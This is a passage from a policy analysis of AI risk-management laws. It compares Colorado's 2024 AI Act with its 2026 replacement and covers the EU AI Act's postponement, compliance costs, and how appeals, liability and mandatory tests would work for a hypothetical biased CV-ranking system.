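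Openness can make box-ticking worse if only honest firms suffer for it. A firm knows its own hazards best, so it can leave out those an inspector is unlikely to find. One remedy is to penalise firms more for failing to look for faults than for finding them. US regulators have tried to assure firms that they will generally not use internal environmental audits against them. Similarly, the EU AI Act requires authorities to consider self-reporting when they set a fine.

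Researchers still have time to prepare a better test of Europe's law. Most older hiring systems will stay outside the duties that start in December 2027, so researchers could compare wrongful rejections under new and old systems, before and after that date. They would have to account for newer software being more accurate regardless of the law. They would also need error rates from providers of older systems, who will have no duty under the Act to supply them.

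## The case against requiring programmes, and the laws repealed or postponed

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required many private companies to run risk management programmes. Critics argued that such programmes could cost more than they were worth, even if they prevented harm, and that the law would oblige companies to do things a government has no right to demand. Legislators replaced the act in May 2026, before it took effect. Two months later the EU kept its own requirement but postponed it, so neither requirement has been tested in practice.

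### What Colorado's 2024 Act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on characteristics such as age, disability, race or sex. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme as an "iterative process", reviewing and updating it throughout the system's life.

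Colorado's law required the programme to be reasonable, considering NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, as well as the deployer's size, systems and data. The NIST framework would therefore have become a legal benchmark in Colorado while remaining voluntary elsewhere.

Deployers had to complete an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of a substantial modification. Each assessment covered the system's purpose, its data, any risk of discrimination, the metrics used to evaluate it and the monitoring after release. Deployers also had to review the system separately each year to check that it was not causing discrimination. A deployer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general, who could also demand to see the programme's documents.

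In return, the Act gave companies some legal protection. A court would presume that a deployer that followed these rules had taken reasonable care, unless the attorney general showed otherwise. A company would also have had a defence if it found and fixed a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed a recognised framework. This defence would have reduced companies' incentive to avoid looking for faults, an incentive that Coglianese and Lazer identified as a weakness of planning duties.

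Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time staff did not need a programme or impact assessments if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data.

For the CV-ranking system, the Act would have required the employer to run the programme, whereas EU law gives that duty to the provider. The employer is better placed to notice that recruiters stop reading partway down the list. However, because a career gap is not a protected characteristic, the employer would have had to address the system's penalty for gaps only if it unlawfully disadvantaged a protected group, such as women or disabled people.

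### The objections and the lawsuit

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act on 17 May 2024. As Davis Wright Tremaine recounts, he said it created a "complex compliance regime" and asked for amendments to reduce the burden. The Act was due to start on 1 February 2026, but by April 2026 the date had moved to 30 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

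On 9 April 2026 xAI, which develops the Grok language model, sued to block Colorado's AI Act. It brought six constitutional claims, on grounds including free speech, interstate commerce and equal protection, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that Colorado was trying to "embed the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems".

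The US government joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. The National Law Review describes this as the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the president's executive order of December 2025. The Justice Department (2026) objected that Colorado required companies to prevent even unintentional differences in outcomes between groups. It also objected to an exemption for systems used only to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The government argued in its complaint that deployers would adjust their systems by race and sex to remove differences that no court had found unlawful.

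This argument applies well beyond Colorado, because many risk management programmes involve measuring outcomes by group and acting on the differences. It is stronger against some corrections than others. Adding points to women's scores would treat applicants differently because of their sex, whereas removing the career-gap feature from the CV system applies equally to every applicant and does not require the provider to know anyone's sex. No court has ruled on the government's argument.

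On 27 April a magistrate judge granted the parties' request to pause enforcement. Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that the new bill had broad bipartisan support.

### What Colorado kept and dropped

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers a narrower set of systems and mainly gives rights to the people affected.

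| | 2024 Act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against discrimination | Yes | Dropped |
| Deployer's risk management programme | Yes | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | Every year and after substantial changes | Dropped |
| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Notice that the company uses the technology | Before the decision | Kept; a prominent public notice is enough |
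| Explanation of an adverse decision | The principal reasons and the AI's contribution | The decision and the technology's role, within 30 days |
| Correction of personal data | Yes | Kept, but not for scores or predictions |
| Human review of an adverse decision | If technically feasible | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Records | Impact assessments, for three years after the system's last use | Proof of compliance, for three years after each decision |

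The new law sets a higher standard for human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, consider the relevant evidence, and not default to the system's output. If a rejected applicant obtained a review, a recruiter who glanced at her score and confirmed it would not meet this standard.

In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), EPIC, a US privacy group, objects that the legislature removed "many important safety and testing requirements", including the risk management programme, the impact assessments and the duty of care. It also criticises the exemptions for many of the industries likely to use AI systems, and objects that individuals cannot sue companies for breaking the new law.

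Supporters of the change can reasonably answer that a yearly assessment of every covered system takes time even where nothing has gone wrong, and that notices and reviews help applicants directly. But those rights depend on applicants using them, whereas the 2024 Act would have required employers to look for discrimination even if no applicant complained.

Enforcement may also be weak. The legislature gave the state's legal department $46,190 for the 2026–27 financial year, assuming it would need the equivalent of 0.4 more employees. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give companies 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office brought and how many companies failed to fix violations in time.

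The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed draft rules on 11 August and took comments until 26 October. The draft rules include detailed standards for explanations and for meaningful human review, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, when the new law takes effect.

The April court order also covers the replacement law. xAI has 28 days after the attorney general adopts the final rules to request an injunction, and the attorney general cannot act on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court decides on that request. xAI had not made the request by mid-November. If the attorney general adopted the rules on 1 January, xAI could wait until 29 January, and the court would then need time to decide. Companies that break the new law in its first weeks will therefore probably face no state action.

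### The EU's postponement

The EU postponed its main duties for high-risk AI systems six days before the first of them were due to begin. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start for Annex III uses, such as hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

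The official reasons for the postponement were that technical standards and guidance were late and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not ready. The legislature concluded that keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs. A provider that designed its risk file in early 2026 might have had to redo it once the European standard appeared. Applicants would have gained little from rules that no authority was ready to enforce.

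However, companies could have started with Article 9 itself, since a provider doesn't need a finished standard to compare error rates for people with and without career gaps. The delay also leaves 16 months in which neither the provider nor the employer has to do this work under the AI Act. The new dates are fixed, so the same problem could return if the standards are late again. The legislature calls on the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time.

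Critics worry more about systems that providers release before the new dates. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act. Caroli warned that a hiring system sold before December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless the provider substantially alters it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called this "a loophole" that gives companies a reason to release their riskiest systems early.

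They spoke in April, before the text was final, but much of their concern still applies to the final version. The exemption for older systems whose design stays the same applies to a type and model, not to each copy. If the provider lawfully sold the CV system to one employer in November 2027, it could sell the same design to hundreds more in 2028 and later without meeting the new requirements.

A provider that never improves its design will lose customers to competitors, and large employers can refuse to buy a system that does not meet the new rules. Equality and data protection law apply to old systems too. But an employer that is satisfied with its CV-screening system may keep it for years, and the AI Act would not require the provider to find out whether the system penalises people for career gaps.

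The critics also object to how the changes came about. Soares cites an analysis by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. This suggests that the Commission heard much more about the burden of the rules than about the harm of not having them, though it doesn't mean the companies' concerns about missing standards are wrong.

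### What a programme costs and who pays

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act estimated the cost per system, which the 2026 regulation does not. The Commission assumed that an average high-risk system was worth about €170,000. Meeting the requirements would cost the provider €6,000 to €7,000, and checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's value. The Commission expected human oversight to cost the organisation using the system a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

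The study behind the proposal had a higher estimate of about €29,000 per system, or 17% of the same value, for a company that was not already doing any of the required work. It estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. All these figures are forecasts from 2021, before anyone knew the final text or the standards, so they are only a rough guide to costs in 2027.

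A provider's compliance costs depend little on how many customers it has. If meeting and checking the requirements cost €14,500, a provider with ten customers could recover it by charging each €1,450 more. A new company with one customer would have to charge that customer the whole amount or absorb it. A quality management system would make the difference much larger. The objection that programmes favour big companies is therefore serious, and the 2026 amendments partly address it by letting all small and medium-sized providers use a simplified quality management system.

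The deployer's costs grow with use. In the CV example, recruiters reread the low-ranked CVs that show a career gap. If nearly all the 3,000 unqualified applicants with a gap rank low, as well as the 160 qualified people whom the ranking places too low, that is about 3,160 CVs a year. At three minutes each and €40 an hour:

3,160 × 3 ÷ 60 × €40 = €6,320.

This is within the Commission's range. When the review works as planned, it gives 40 more qualified people a chance of an interview, at about €158 each. The employer may consider that too much, since it may gain little from each of them. But dropping the review would shift the burden to the 40 applicants, who would lose that chance.

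### What the alternatives would catch

A legislature that doesn't want to require programmes can instead give people rights to information and appeal, make companies pay for harm, or require tests. These options would work quite differently for the CV system.

The employer would tell applicants that software helped to rank them and how to ask for a review. Suppose it rejects nearly all 50,000 applicants and 5% of those rejected ask for a review, whether or not they are qualified. It would receive about 2,500 requests. The original ranking wrongly rejected 220 qualified people with a gap, and only 11 of them would ask. Even if the reviewers corrected all 11 mistakes, the other 209 people would still be wrongly rejected.

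Appeals are better at catching individual errors. If the software misread the dates on an applicant's two-column CV, she could ask for her data and spot the mistake, which would hardly show in an average error rate. In Colorado she could have the dates corrected but would have no right to a corrected score, so she would also need the human review.

Colorado also requires developers to tell deployers about a system's known limitations, but a developer that has never tested for career gaps may have nothing to disclose about them.

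**Liability after harm.** Under SB 26-189, a court that finds discrimination under existing state law must divide fault between the developer and the deployer. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, marketed or otherwise provided for. A company generally cannot use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other. These rules put pressure on the company that can fix the problem. In hiring, that is the developer if the system's ranking is biased, and the employer if its recruiters stop reading applications.

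Liability can also cover harms that no regulator or risk assessor foresaw. But a rejected applicant would have to suspect discrimination, connect the career-gap penalty to a protected characteristic and find evidence. If one in a hundred people harmed by unlawful discrimination sued and won full compensation, the companies would pay for about 1% of the harm and have little incentive to spend money preventing it.

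A mandatory test that compared applicants with and without a career gap would find the 12-point difference before release. A test limited to sex and race, like New York City's audit, might miss it. Legislators could also add a pass mark. If the law set a 3-point limit for the software alone, removing the career-gap feature would not be enough, because the difference would still be 6 points. The provider would have to keep improving the model and could not rely on recruiters to correct its mistakes.

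In this respect a strict test could protect applicants better than a programme that depends on people who get tired. But legislators would have to choose the groups and the limit for each kind of system, and the test would not detect recruiters reading less carefully six months after release.

| | Model penalises career gaps | Software misreads one CV | Recruiters stop reviewing carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
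| Disclosure and appeal | Corrects a few cases | Likely to help if the applicant asks | Corrects a few cases |
| Liability | Only if unlawful and someone can prove it | Unlikely | Only if unlawful and someone can prove it |
| Mandatory test alone | Yes, if it covers career gaps | Unlikely | No |
| Risk management programme | Yes, if someone identifies the hazard | Unlikely without complaints | Yes, if the employer monitors the review |

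The programme covers the most in this example, but each "yes" depends on the company looking for problems and not just filling in forms. An appeal involves an applicant and a lawsuit involves a court, and neither has a reason to accept the company's own account.

Colorado's 2024 Act required both a risk management programme and appeals, so an employer could have used a run of successful appeals from applicants with career gaps to find the fault in the ranking. Under the law that replaced it, an employer that reverses ten such rejections must keep records of its compliance but has no duty to check what the rejections have in common.
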